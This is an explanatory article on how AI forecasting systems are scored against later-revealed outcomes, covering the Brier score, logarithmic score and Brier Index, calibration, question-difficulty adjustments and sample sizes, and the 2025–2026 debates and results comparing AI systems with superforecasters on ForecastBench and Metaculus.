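# Scoring AI predictions against later-revealed outcomes

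## How a prediction is scored once the outcome is known

Outcome scoring tests how well an AI system predicts the future. Evaluators ask the system about events whose outcomes nobody can look up yet and record the probability it gives to each event. Once the outcomes are known, they turn the probabilities into a score and compare it with the scores of other systems, human forecasters and betting markets. Most evaluations still use the formula that the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in the *Monthly Weather Review* in 1950. Psychologists later used the method to pick out superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

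Testing AI on predictions is appealing partly because the test is hard to cheat. Most AI tests have a fixed answer key, which may have been in a model's training data, but a question about next month has no answer yet. Two projects of this kind come up often. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in *ForecastBench* (2025), and publishes new questions every two weeks. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series of tournaments in which AI bots compete with one another and with Pro forecasters, people whom Metaculus selects for their strong records and pays.

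### From question to score

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tests eight AI models on FABench, a set of 287 forecasting questions. The test is a backtest, meaning the events were already over when the models answered, but the models could use only information from before July 1. One question was whether the Bank of Korea, in its decision of July 16, 2026, would leave its base rate unchanged at 2.50%. Its forecast horizon, the time between the forecast and the date the question resolves, is fifteen days. Each question has a resolution rule that names the source used to settle it, in this case the official announcement. The question resolves Yes if the bank held the rate and No if it changed it.

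Without a search tool, the models extrapolated from a long run of unchanged rates and gave a hold a probability between 0.60 and 0.83. With search, they found a split vote on the bank's committee, guidance from its governor and news of accelerating inflation, and none gave a hold a probability above 0.30. The bank raised the rate, so the question resolved No.

A resolution rule must also cover unusual outcomes in advance. Another FABench question is whether the Seattle Seahawks will beat the New England Patriots in the opening game of the American football season. A tie counts as No, and the question is left unresolved if the game is postponed and not over by the end of the scheduled day. Without such clauses, the evaluators would have to interpret the question after seeing each forecaster's prediction.

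ForecastBench has two kinds of question. A market question comes from a prediction market or forecasting platform, so it already has a crowd price or probability. One example is whether the Cavendish banana will fall below half of world banana exports in any year before 2035, which the Metaculus crowd put at 48% in July 2024. A dataset question combines a template with a regularly updated data series. One such question is whether the average temperature at the weather station in Abbeville, France, will be higher on some later date than on the day forecasts are due. Karger and colleagues ask for eight forecasts on the temperature question, for dates from a week to ten years away.

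### The Brier score, the logarithmic score and the Brier Index

Code the outcome *y* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score of a forecast *p* is the squared gap between the two, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over all *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

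The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and negative otherwise, so higher scores are better. A model that gave a 0.83 chance to a Korean hold gave 0.17 to the actual outcome, so its score is ln 0.17, or −1.77.

The two scores treat confident mistakes differently. Another FABench question asked whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. The industry consensus was well above that, though a few forecasters gave lower forecasts, and the models put the probability between 0.72 and 0.99. The film opened at $43.1 million, below every published forecast.

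| Forecast | Probability of Yes | Outcome | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean hold, highest without search | 0.83 | No | 0.69 | −1.77 |
| Korean hold, upper limit with search | 0.30 | No | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| *Moana*, lowest | 0.72 | No | 0.52 | −1.27 |
| *Moana*, highest | 0.99 | No | 0.98 | −4.61 |

If the boldest model had forecast 0.999 for *Moana*, its Brier score would have risen only from 0.98 to 0.998, but its logarithmic score would have dropped to −6.9. A forecast of exactly 100% that turns out wrong gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity. Metaculus therefore limits forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, according to its *Scores FAQ*. The choice between the two scores matters most for rare events. If one forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens, their Brier scores are nearly identical, even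 though the second forecaster's probability was a hundred times lower.

Brier scores are also hard to read, because their unit is a squared probability. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed a rescaled version that ForecastBench now uses as its headline number:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

A constant 50% forecast gets an Index of 50, and a perfect forecast gets 100. A forecaster who gives 70% to every event that happens and 30% to every event that doesn't gets 70. The Index is not the percentage of correct answers. A forecaster who gives 51% and 49% instead is on the right side of 50% every time but gets an Index of 51.

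The square root also makes the same reduction in Brier score add more points near the top of the Index. Cutting the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1.0 point, while cutting it from 0.09 to 0.08 adds 1.7. A trend that is a straight line in one unit is therefore a curve in the other, which matters when extrapolating it.

### Why honesty pays

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.7 and a forecaster announces *p*. Seven times in ten the event happens and the forecaster's Brier score is (1 − *p*)². Three times in ten it doesn't, and the score is *p*². The expected score is

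0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*² = *p*² − 1.4*p* + 0.7 = (*p* − 0.7)² + 0.21

The average penalty is lowest at *p* = 0.7, where it is 0.21. Rounding up to 0.9 to look decisive raises the average penalty by 0.04. The 0.21 is due to chance, and skill can't remove it, because even a forecaster who knows the odds exactly does not know whether this particular event will happen.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they truly believe, provided that the forecast does not affect the event. The logarithmic score is also proper, but many natural-looking rules are not. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome instead of its square, the expected penalty in the example would be 0.7 − 0.4*p*, and the forecaster would do best by announcing 100%. Metaculus illustrates the same problem with a die. Under a rule that sets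 the score equal to the probability given to the actual result, a forecaster averages 0.80 by claiming a 5% chance of rolling a six, but only 0.72 by giving the honest 17%.

The Brier Index fails this test when there is only one question, because it then reduces to that unsquared gap. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the Index was strictly proper, but corrected this in March 2026 after two readers objected. The flaw matters little in practice. With ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the forecast that maximises the expected Index is already very close to the honest one, and ForecastBench has hundreds of questions. The Index also ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, because it takes the square root only after averaging.

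Timing can also make a scoring rule improper. "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve Yes on any day but can resolve No only at the deadline. If a platform averaged a forecaster's score over only the days until resolution, forecasters could improve their expected score by predicting nearly 100% early on and lowering the prediction later. Metaculus prevents this by assigning a score of zero to every day between an early resolution and the scheduled close.

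### Calibration and discrimination

A single average score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events happen, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% probability occur. Discrimination is the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't.

In an invented example, three of ten questions resolve Yes. One forecaster gives all ten a 30% chance. She is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because she gives every question the same probability, and her Brier score is 0.21. A second forecaster gives 90% to the three events that happen and 60% to the seven that don't. He separates the two groups perfectly but is poorly calibrated, since none of his 60% events happened. His Brier score is 0.255, which is worse than the first forecaster's and slightly worse than the 0.25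 he would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

His forecasts are still more useful to anyone who has seen enough of his past record to correct them. A reader who has learned that his 60% means "no" and his 90% means "yes" can recover nearly perfect predictions. Relabelling can't do the same for a forecaster who says 30% every time, because identical forecasts don't distinguish the events that will happen from those that won't.

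The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score along these lines:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

The uncertainty term depends only on how evenly the outcomes split, so it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for both forecasters. The first forecaster's score is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and the second's is 0.255 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.255. Murphy called the middle term "resolution", a word that forecasting platforms use for something else. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, caution that such decompositions suit repeated forecasts of one kind of event, such as rain tomorrow, and do not carry over easily to a tournament that mixes elections with share prices over different horizons.

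Many AI evaluations report calibration separately, often as the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts forecasts into ten bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. Wang and colleagues found that two leading models with similar accuracy could have very different calibration errors. With search, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had Brier Indexes of 58.4 and 57.5, but calibration errors of 0.058 and 0.110. This difference may not matter to someone who only wants to know which of two events is likelier, but it matters to someone weighing a probability against the cost of insurance, who needs the probability itself to be right.

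### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

A model with a Brier score of 0.17 on one set of questions may be no better than a model with 0.23 on another, because the score depends heavily on how lopsided the outcomes are. A forecaster who gives every question the same probability, equal to the share *r* that resolve Yes, scores *r*(1 − *r*), which is 0.25 if half the questions resolve Yes and 0.16 if a fifth do. In Metaculus's tournament for the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, so anyone who guessed that share and gave every question a 20% chance of Yes would have scored 0.16.

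Wang and colleagues built two other question sets with a forecast date in March 2026. In the first, 22% of questions resolved Yes, compared with 63% in the second. Forecasting the set's Yes rate for every question gets a Brier Index of 58.4 on the first and 51.7 on the second. That gap of almost seven points is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst of the eight models in their main test, so the choice of questions can affect a score as much as the choice of model.

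Scores also depend on the subject of the questions and on how much the question writer favors uncertain outcomes. The raw scores of Metaculus's bots fell between the third and fourth quarters of 2024. Metaculus attributed the drop to its decision to ask more uncertain questions and believed that the bots had actually improved.

Evaluators usually fix this in one of three ways. The simplest is to compare each score with the score from always forecasting the base rate. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without any search tool. On the questions that resolved after mid-2025, a constant forecast at the Yes rate scored 0.216. Four Claude models from the second half of 2025 did modestly better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.234, which is better than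 the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on every question but worse than the constant forecast at the Yes rate. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since nobody knows the Yes rate of a question set in advance.

A variant of this repair, the skill score, divides the gain over a reference by the gain that perfect foresight would bring. On that measure, the best model in FABench removes about 31% of the error of a constant 50% forecast. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* objects that perfection is often unattainable, for the same reason that 0.21 remained in the calculation above. The highest achievable score on FABench is therefore below 100%, but nobody knows by how much.

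A second fix is to score forecasters against one another. Metaculus' peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. A hard question lowers everyone's score, so the difficulty mostly cancels out. With only two forecasters, the result is the head-to-head score. If a bot says 80% and a human says 60%, and the event happens, the bot gets 100 × (ln 0.8 − ln 0.6), or about +29, and the human gets −29. The drawback is that a score depends on who else is forecasting. Zero means average for that group, and +10 against weak bots shows less skill than +10 against professionals. To compare models across varied questions, Metaculus combines many head-to-head results into a single skill score, with OpenAI's older model GPT-4o fixed at zero.

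The third repair estimates how hard each question was and subtracts that estimate from the raw score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* describes the version that ForecastBench uses. For dataset questions, ForecastBench uses a two-way fixed effects model, a regression that treats each raw score as the sum of a forecaster term, a question term and noise, and estimates the two terms together. Suppose one forecaster scores 0.20 on a question with an estimated difficulty of 0.30, and another scores 0.12 on a question with a difficulty of 0.10. Their adjusted scores are −0.10 and +0.02, so the first forecaster comes out ahead despite having the worse raw score. *The Copier Line* reports from the benchmark's code that, for market questions on the main tournament board, difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts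 were due.

The subtraction works only if a question is about equally hard for every forecaster, which can easily fail to be true. A question that depends on yesterday's news is hard for a model without search and easy for a model with it, so a single difficulty number cannot be accurate for both models.

### How many questions it takes

Even when two forecasters answer the same questions, luck is large compared with the differences people want to measure. The comparison should use paired differences, found by subtracting one forecaster's Brier score from the other's on each question, and then average them. For illustration, if these differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of their average over *n* questions is 0.15/√*n*. For a true gap of 0.01 to equal two standard errors, the conventional threshold, the standard error has to be 0.005, which requires √*n* = 30,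 or 900 questions.

With 900 questions and a true gap of exactly 0.01, the measured gap will fall short of the threshold about half the time. Detecting the gap four times out of five takes roughly 1,760 questions. Pairing greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If the two forecasters answered separate sets, and their individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.25 (again an invented figure), each would need to answer 5,000 questions to match the precision of 900 paired ones.

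With up to about 1,500 questions per comparison, Li and colleagues could distinguish a gap of 0.009 between two versions of Claude Opus from zero, but not a gap of 0.004 between two versions of Claude Sonnet. Most comparisons with human forecasters use far fewer questions, because experts are expensive. In the Metaculus tournament of spring 2026, a team of the ten best bots faced a team of ten Pros on 99 questions. Metaculus reports an average head-to-head score of −1.25 for the bots, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. That interval is compatible with a tie or a small lead for either team, and halving its width would take about four times as many questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites an estimate that in a tournament of only 50 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities contain substantial random noise would beat a perfect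 one 24% of the time.

This arithmetic assumes that questions are independent, but real questions are often related. One surprise in inflation can decide a dozen questions about interest rates, bond yields and currencies, and the eight Abbeville forecasts all start from the same day's temperature. If forecasts came in groups of eight, and the score differences within each group had a correlation of 0.5, 900 forecasts would carry only as much information as 200 independent ones. To limit this problem, Metaculus gives some related bot questions a weight below one, and Wang and colleagues allow at most two questions about any one theatre of war.

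## Three views of what a forecasting record shows

Researchers mostly agree on how to score a forecast but disagree about what a good record shows. Some hold that live outcomes are the fairest test of an AI system. Others accept the record but think it covers only a narrow range of questions. Many benchmark builders think that waiting for events takes too long and produces too little evidence. The positions overlap, and the Forecasting Research Institute has published work supporting two of them.

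### The case for live outcomes

The Forecasting Research Institute and Metaculus both run live tests, and the blogger Scott Alexander has written two essays on what the results mean. The basic argument for live tests is that the answers can't leak because they don't exist yet, which is why Metaculus calls the tests "guaranteed leak-proof".

Backtests can't guarantee this, even if evaluators hide every later document. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a time traveler from 2035 who asks whether humanity will find alien life before 2040. The answer must be yes, because the traveler could not grade the prediction until 2040 if the answer were no. They found that a significant share of questions in earlier benchmarks allowed this kind of deduction.

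Live outcomes also remove the need for a grader who understands the subject better than the system does. Someone who marks a model's essay on Korean monetary policy has to know enough to spot its mistakes, which gets harder as models improve. Evaluators can score a forecast against the Bank of Korea's announcement without knowing anything about interest rates. Dan Schwarz, who runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, said in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an edited interview, that superhuman reasoning is hard to measure, and wondered whether people would know it if they saw it. However, one outcome reveals very little about the reasoning behind a forecast. A bad argument for a Korean rate rise would have scored as well as a good one, and it takes a long run of questions to tell good reasoning from bad.

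The last argument is that the scale continues past human level. On an exam with an answer key, systems eventually get everything right and the exam no longer distinguishes them. Metaculus says it can keep making questions harder by making them more niche, more precise and longer-term. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) treats the median superforecaster as a reference point that AI may pass. Alexander notes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) that the scale needs such reference points because evaluators can only rank forecasters against one another. Comparisons with familiar groups such as intelligence analysts show roughly where a system ranks.

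It is less clear how much better than the best humans a forecaster can get. Alexander takes seriously a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think chance limits accuracy and people are already close to that limit. Alexander calls their prediction a great test case and expected a decisive answer within two years. He thinks that if AI keeps improving well past the human level at forecasting, people should worry that it will do the same in other skills, such as persuasion and research.

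A reply to his essay, *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, accepts the limit but rejects forecasting as the test case. It compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. A game between two top teams is close to a coin flip, and no amount of intelligence would make it much more predictable. The author's earlier research on football, baseball and film revenue found that prediction markets beat simple polls and statistical models by only a very small margin. On this account, AI will become slightly superhuman at forecasting and vastly superhuman at most other things, so a plateau in forecasting scores would be weak evidence about AI in general. The argument also weakens Metaculus' claim about harder questions. A question about 2040 is harder than one about next week, but much of the added difficulty is chance, which gives a better forecaster no further advantage.

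People who trust live tests may still doubt that AI has caught up with human forecasters. In May 2026, *AI forecasting in 2026*, which draws together eleven analyses by Metaculus, ranked human professionals ahead of AI. It rejected claims of parity because they relied on backtest results that nobody had reliably reproduced in large live tests. Two months later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity on the institute's own live benchmark.

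### Alexander's two essays

In his July essay, Alexander judged the best AI systems and the best humans too close to tell apart, then asked what cheap forecasts would change. He asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds and other respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a 7% chance after five minutes, at a cost of $8. A team of human superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars, so few people would hire one for such a question. Nobody can check the answer until 2040, so Alexander compared it with the 8.8% from a rival company's system, Preseen, and a human superforecaster's 5–10%. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but forecasters who read the same sources can easily make the same mistake.

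He also proposed that a good record could entitle AI to hold opinions. Companies train chatbots to stay neutral on contested subjects, partly because people can't agree on whose opinions they should have. A method that predicts best on a benchmark would offer a neutral standard. A chatbot could then describe what the country might look like under each presidential candidate and leave the choice to the voter.

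This proposal assumes that accuracy on questions with quick answers carries over to questions with slow or disputed ones, which Alexander himself doubted. When he asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centers, FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. His own movement had put much of its money and energy into such a treaty. He admitted that it was "a bad look" to reject the first forecast that conflicted with his worldview, but decided that the question was too unlike the ones on which the systems had proved accurate.

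In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI now equals or beats top humans on ordinary forecasting questions, a contest he considered over by November. He says the remaining task is to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question, such as what a policy would cause or how fast AI itself will advance.

### The case that the record is narrow

The company Good Judgment starts its argument from that decay. It accepts that AI forecasts some things well but denies that these are the things decision-makers need to know. It has a commercial stake in the dispute because it sells forecasts by human superforecasters to governments, charities and companies. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the company's position that the best answer is superforecasters and AI together.

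Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* begins with the dataset questions, which come with long histories and clear base rates that suit a language model. The company points out that nobody would hire superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, because meteorological models already do that. An AI system that beats political forecasters at predicting the weather has not shown much, though beating the meteorological models would be notable.

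The Forecasting Research Institute partly agrees, and puts more weight on market questions because they often require judgment about one-off events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues in response that many market questions are effectively dataset questions. Its examples are whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which sports databases and climate records can settle. This objection is stronger for the climate question than for the football one, because forecasting Messi's goals also requires judging his fitness and how long his team will stay in the tournament.

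Good Judgment thinks humans keep their advantage where data are sparse and conditions are changing. It cites the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when futures traders swung towards the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment's superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, because the Fed had given no such signal, and they were right. The company argues that an AI system anchored to market prices would have moved with the market. But Good Judgment chose this case itself, and one success can't show how often holding steady is right.

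Other complaints concern work that the benchmark leaves out. ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, whereas most of Good Judgment's clients want a range of possible outcomes and the reasons behind it. Live testing can cover more than yes-or-no questions, since Metaculus already scores numeric and multiple-choice forecasts. Question writing is a harder gap to fill. In Good Judgment's trials, AI wrote questions that relied on data nobody collects, wrote ambiguous resolution rules and failed to account for the political context. AI agents did write most of the questions in FABench, but Wang and colleagues also used some manual steps, and many of those questions followed templates for scheduled releases such as company earnings. Such templates don't meet the needs of a client who doesn't yet know what to ask.

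These criticisms are compatible with scoring forecasts by outcomes. Good Judgment would like an open contest between humans and AI in which decision-makers nominate the questions, the horizons vary, and forecasters can update their answers. The criticism of narrowness also applies to human forecasters. If a short-range record is weak evidence about an AI system's view of 2040, it is also weak evidence about a person's. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) had already described superforecasters as an imperfect fit for long-term questions.

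Schwarz reported a version of the argument from one of the best forecasters he had worked with. This forecaster expected to lose to FutureSearch's system on familiar, near-term questions, but to have a huge edge in a world transformed by AI, where precedents would be misleading and forecasters would need imagination. Schwarz disagreed, but conceded that the claim is hard to test before such a world arrives.

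### De Neufville's change of mind

In July 2025 Robert de Neufville, who writes the newsletter *Telling the Future*, published a post called *Language Models Still Can't Forecast*, arguing that the best models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In August 2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, he wrote that his claim had probably been true at the time, but that AI was now close. He disclosed that he had by then begun working with Preseen.

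One reason was that language models had solved important open problems in mathematics, after he had doubted they could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge. He had also changed his mind about judgment. He still thinks AI generally has worse judgment than people, who learn from experience how things tend to go. But he now suspects that human forecasters often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long. AI can do that analysis. For one tournament question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

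This directly challenges Good Judgment's view that judgment is what remains when the data run out. De Neufville's examples show AI finding data that most people would not have looked for, so the data may run out later than Good Judgment supposes, but they don't show what happens when there is nothing to find. He was also cautious about the evidence, comparing recent tournament results to exhibition matches. He now thinks the harder problem may be putting forecasts to use, because a single probability doesn't tell a decision-maker why something is likely or what would change that.

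### The case for not waiting

Both camps so far rely on events that have yet to happen. Many benchmark builders think this is too slow. Wang and colleagues complain that every round of a live test is tied to the calendar, that evaluators can ask only about events that are still pending, and that nobody can compare scores from different periods. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) stresses that developers must wait days or weeks to learn whether a change to their system helped.

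Schwarz says the delay matters more for AI than for people. A year-long tournament shows who was best a year ago, which is still useful for humans because they improve little in a year, but by then an AI system is out of date. In August 2025 his company, FutureSearch, published a ranking of stocks based on its forecasts. Ten months later the resulting portfolio looked extremely good, but to him this showed only that the company's method had been good ten months before. He prefers backtests, which he calls "pastcasting", where a model forecasts from a stored copy of the internet. FutureSearch had a score for Anthropic's Claude Fable within 24 hours of its release. The company's current test, which the research organization Epoch AI describes in *BTF-3*, has 1,907 resolved questions.

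Live evidence is also sparse. Telling close rivals apart takes many questions, and good ones are hard to write. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* reports that even Metaculus, with its professional question writers, annuls about 8% of its questions. For some subjects, waiting longer hardly helps. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) note that rare events provide few outcomes to score, and that history happens only once, so nobody can check a forecast of what a different policy would have done. To get around these problems, they ask for forecasts about a computer strategy game, which evaluators can play forward immediately or replay with one thing changed. All three work at the Forecasting Research Institute, and Karger also helped create ForecastBench.

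Another complaint is that live scores are hard to interpret, because when a system does its own searching, its score combines its skill at finding evidence with its skill at reasoning from it. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) separate the two in *ForecastGym* by saving what several search services return while a question is open. After the question resolves, they give different models the same saved results, or give one model the results from different services. A live test can't be rerun this way because the news will have changed by the second attempt.

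In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) defend backtesting by arguing that the forecast worth measuring is the one a model would have made at a past date, when a trader or analyst could have acted on it. They compare that forecast with both the outcome and the market price at that date. ForecastBench also collects both, so its users can make the same comparison but have to wait for the outcomes.

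Some researchers check whether a system's forecasts are consistent with one another instead of comparing them with outcomes. If a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2030 and a 20% chance by 2035, at least one number is wrong, whatever happens.

Few of these researchers want to abolish live tests. Lee and colleagues present their game as a complement to real-world questions, and Tao and colleagues collect their evidence live. Metaculus recommends that bot developers run backtests with strict cutoffs, but it does not accept the results as proof of parity.

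### Where they disagree

Five disagreements remain, and evidence can at least narrow them.

Whether AI has matched the best human forecasters depends partly on which humans it is compared with. ForecastBench compares current systems with superforecasters who answered a different set of questions in 2024. Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts, whereas it uses teams. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

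A high score may not show forecasting ability, because a system that looks up the market price and repeats it will also score well. Good Judgment says nobody has established whether the leading systems on ForecastBench do this. ForecastGym and FABench hide market prices from the models to try to prevent it.

The dispute over faster scoring is about whether a system that scores best in a backtest also scores best on live questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists this as an open research question.

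Despite their different tones, Alexander and Good Judgment both doubt that a short-range record is enough for distant questions. But Alexander expects researchers to measure how quickly accuracy falls as questions become less familiar, while Good Judgment expects human judgment to remain necessary.

The last disagreement is about forecasts that people act on. Alexander looks forward to businesses asking AI, before they start work on a new product, how much money it will make. If the forecast is low and the business cancels the product, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns of self-fulfilling predictions and asks what would happen if a whole society relied on a few AI companies for its decisions. Backtests and simulated games can't show that, because nobody in the past or in the game reads the forecast. A live test can't either if its forecasts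 stay private until the questions resolve.

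## Whether AI matches the best human forecasters on resolved questions

In 2022 Zou and colleagues released Autocast, a collection of past tournament questions with a dated news archive, and the language models they tested forecast much worse than the human crowd. Two years later Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched the news and combined several forecasts. Its Brier score of 0.179 was close to the 0.149 scored by the crowd on forecasting platforms. But anyone can join such a crowd, and forecasters chosen for their records are harder to beat. In the first ForecastBench comparison, in July 2024, superforecasters clearly beat the best model on 200 questions (p < 0.001). A year later, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* reported that on 464 Metaculus questions, newer models seemed to have passed the crowd but were still significantly worse than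 the experts.

### The July 2026 parity result

Each ForecastBench round has 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. The Forecasting Research Institute scores the two sets separately and weights them equally.

Teams can enter almost anything on the tournament board, including a model with a search engine or several models combined. A separate baseline board lists models without tools. After about ten days, once at least 225 dataset questions have resolved, a new entry appears on a preliminary board that ranks only dataset forecasts. It joins the main board after 50 days, roughly the time the institute found it needs for a reliable estimate.

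The human baseline comes from forecasts that 39 superforecasters made in July 2024, and it has not changed since. AI systems are compared against the median of those forecasts on each question.

In October 2025 the superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had 0.101. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. After the institute opened the board to outside teams, the superforecasters' lead shrank to 0.017. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds estimated that this lead equaled about one year of AI progress. On the Brier Index, Kučinskas and colleagues reported 70.6 for the superforecasters and 67.9 for the two best systems. Bastani and colleagues also extrapolated the trend and expected AI to match superforecasters on dataset questions in June 2026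 and on market questions in August. AI did so about a month earlier than expected on both types of question.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. For each system, it calculated a one-sided p-value, the probability that luck would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from the company Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that luck would produce such a gap about one time in seven, which is too often to rule out equal accuracy but only weakly supports it. The table that the institute posted with the announcement, and that de Neufville reproduced, still had the superforecasters in the top row.

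On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, the first time any named system had done so, and one anonymous entry did too. Earlier in the year, Good Judgment had pointed to these same questions as the clearest human advantage, with the superforecasters ahead by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index. Score gaps are meaningful mainly within a single day's table, because the anchor used to rescale the scores moves over time. That movement lowered the superforecasters' published Index by 4.7 points in four months, though they made no new forecasts, so subtracting one table from another doesn't show how fast AI caught up.

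On the preliminary board, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions. Until shortly before, only one entry, from Google DeepMind, had done so. The top three all came from one company, Torchcast. The institute's analysis suggests that these early rankings are stable, but they can include only questions that resolve quickly, and Good Judgment noted that earlier AI leads on this board had faded between March and April.

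The Forecasting Research Institute warned that the results may shift as more questions resolve, and that the confidence intervals overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. As of early December, it does not appear to have published results from its planned fall round with superforecasters.

### Ten Pros against the ten best bots

Metaculus runs a more direct test, because its humans and bots answer the same questions at nearly the same time. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pro forecasters answered 99 of these, which Metaculus picked at random from each week's list.

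The Pros had three days for each question. They could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes, and Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that no bot could copy them. Metaculus then treated each side as a team, whose forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' probabilities.

Metaculus chose the bot team by ranking all the bots on the questions that the Pros did *not* answer. This is a good design because picking the ten bots that did best on the shared questions would have included some that were just lucky on those questions, making the team look better than it was.

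*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), Metaculus's newest report, covers a series of six comparisons. A negative score means the Pros did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
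| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

The last interval is calculated from the summer's two-sided p-value of 0.935 and mean of −0.26, which together imply a standard error of about 3.2 points.

Because these scores are logarithmic, they convert into ratios of probabilities. If every question had been yes-or-no, a score of −20.03 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did. A score of −1.25 would mean just over 1% less, and −0.26 would mean about a quarter of 1% less.

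The first four tournaments showed no progress relative to the Pros, which surprised Metaculus, but then most of the gap disappeared within a year. A change in question difficulty can't easily explain this, since both teams faced the same questions. Better models must be part of the reason, but so is the software that people build around them. Metaculus enters its own bots with a single fixed prompt and a news search, and changes only the model. The best of these bots came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 the best one came 18th out of 173, beaten by systems that ran several searches, combined several models and checked their own work. So "AI" in these results mostly means specialised systems. Alexander estimated in November that ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind them.

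The Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions in the spring. If each question were a coin flip, a split that lopsided would come up less than one time in a hundred. But forecasters can win more questions without being more accurate, because the size of each win also matters. Suppose the Pros give an event 97% and the bots give it 94%. The Pros score 3 points more than the bots if it happens and 69 points less if it doesn't. With a true probability of 95%, the Pros would win nineteen questions out of twenty and still end up slightly behind on average. Something like this seems to have happened in the spring, because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins than the Pros' wins.

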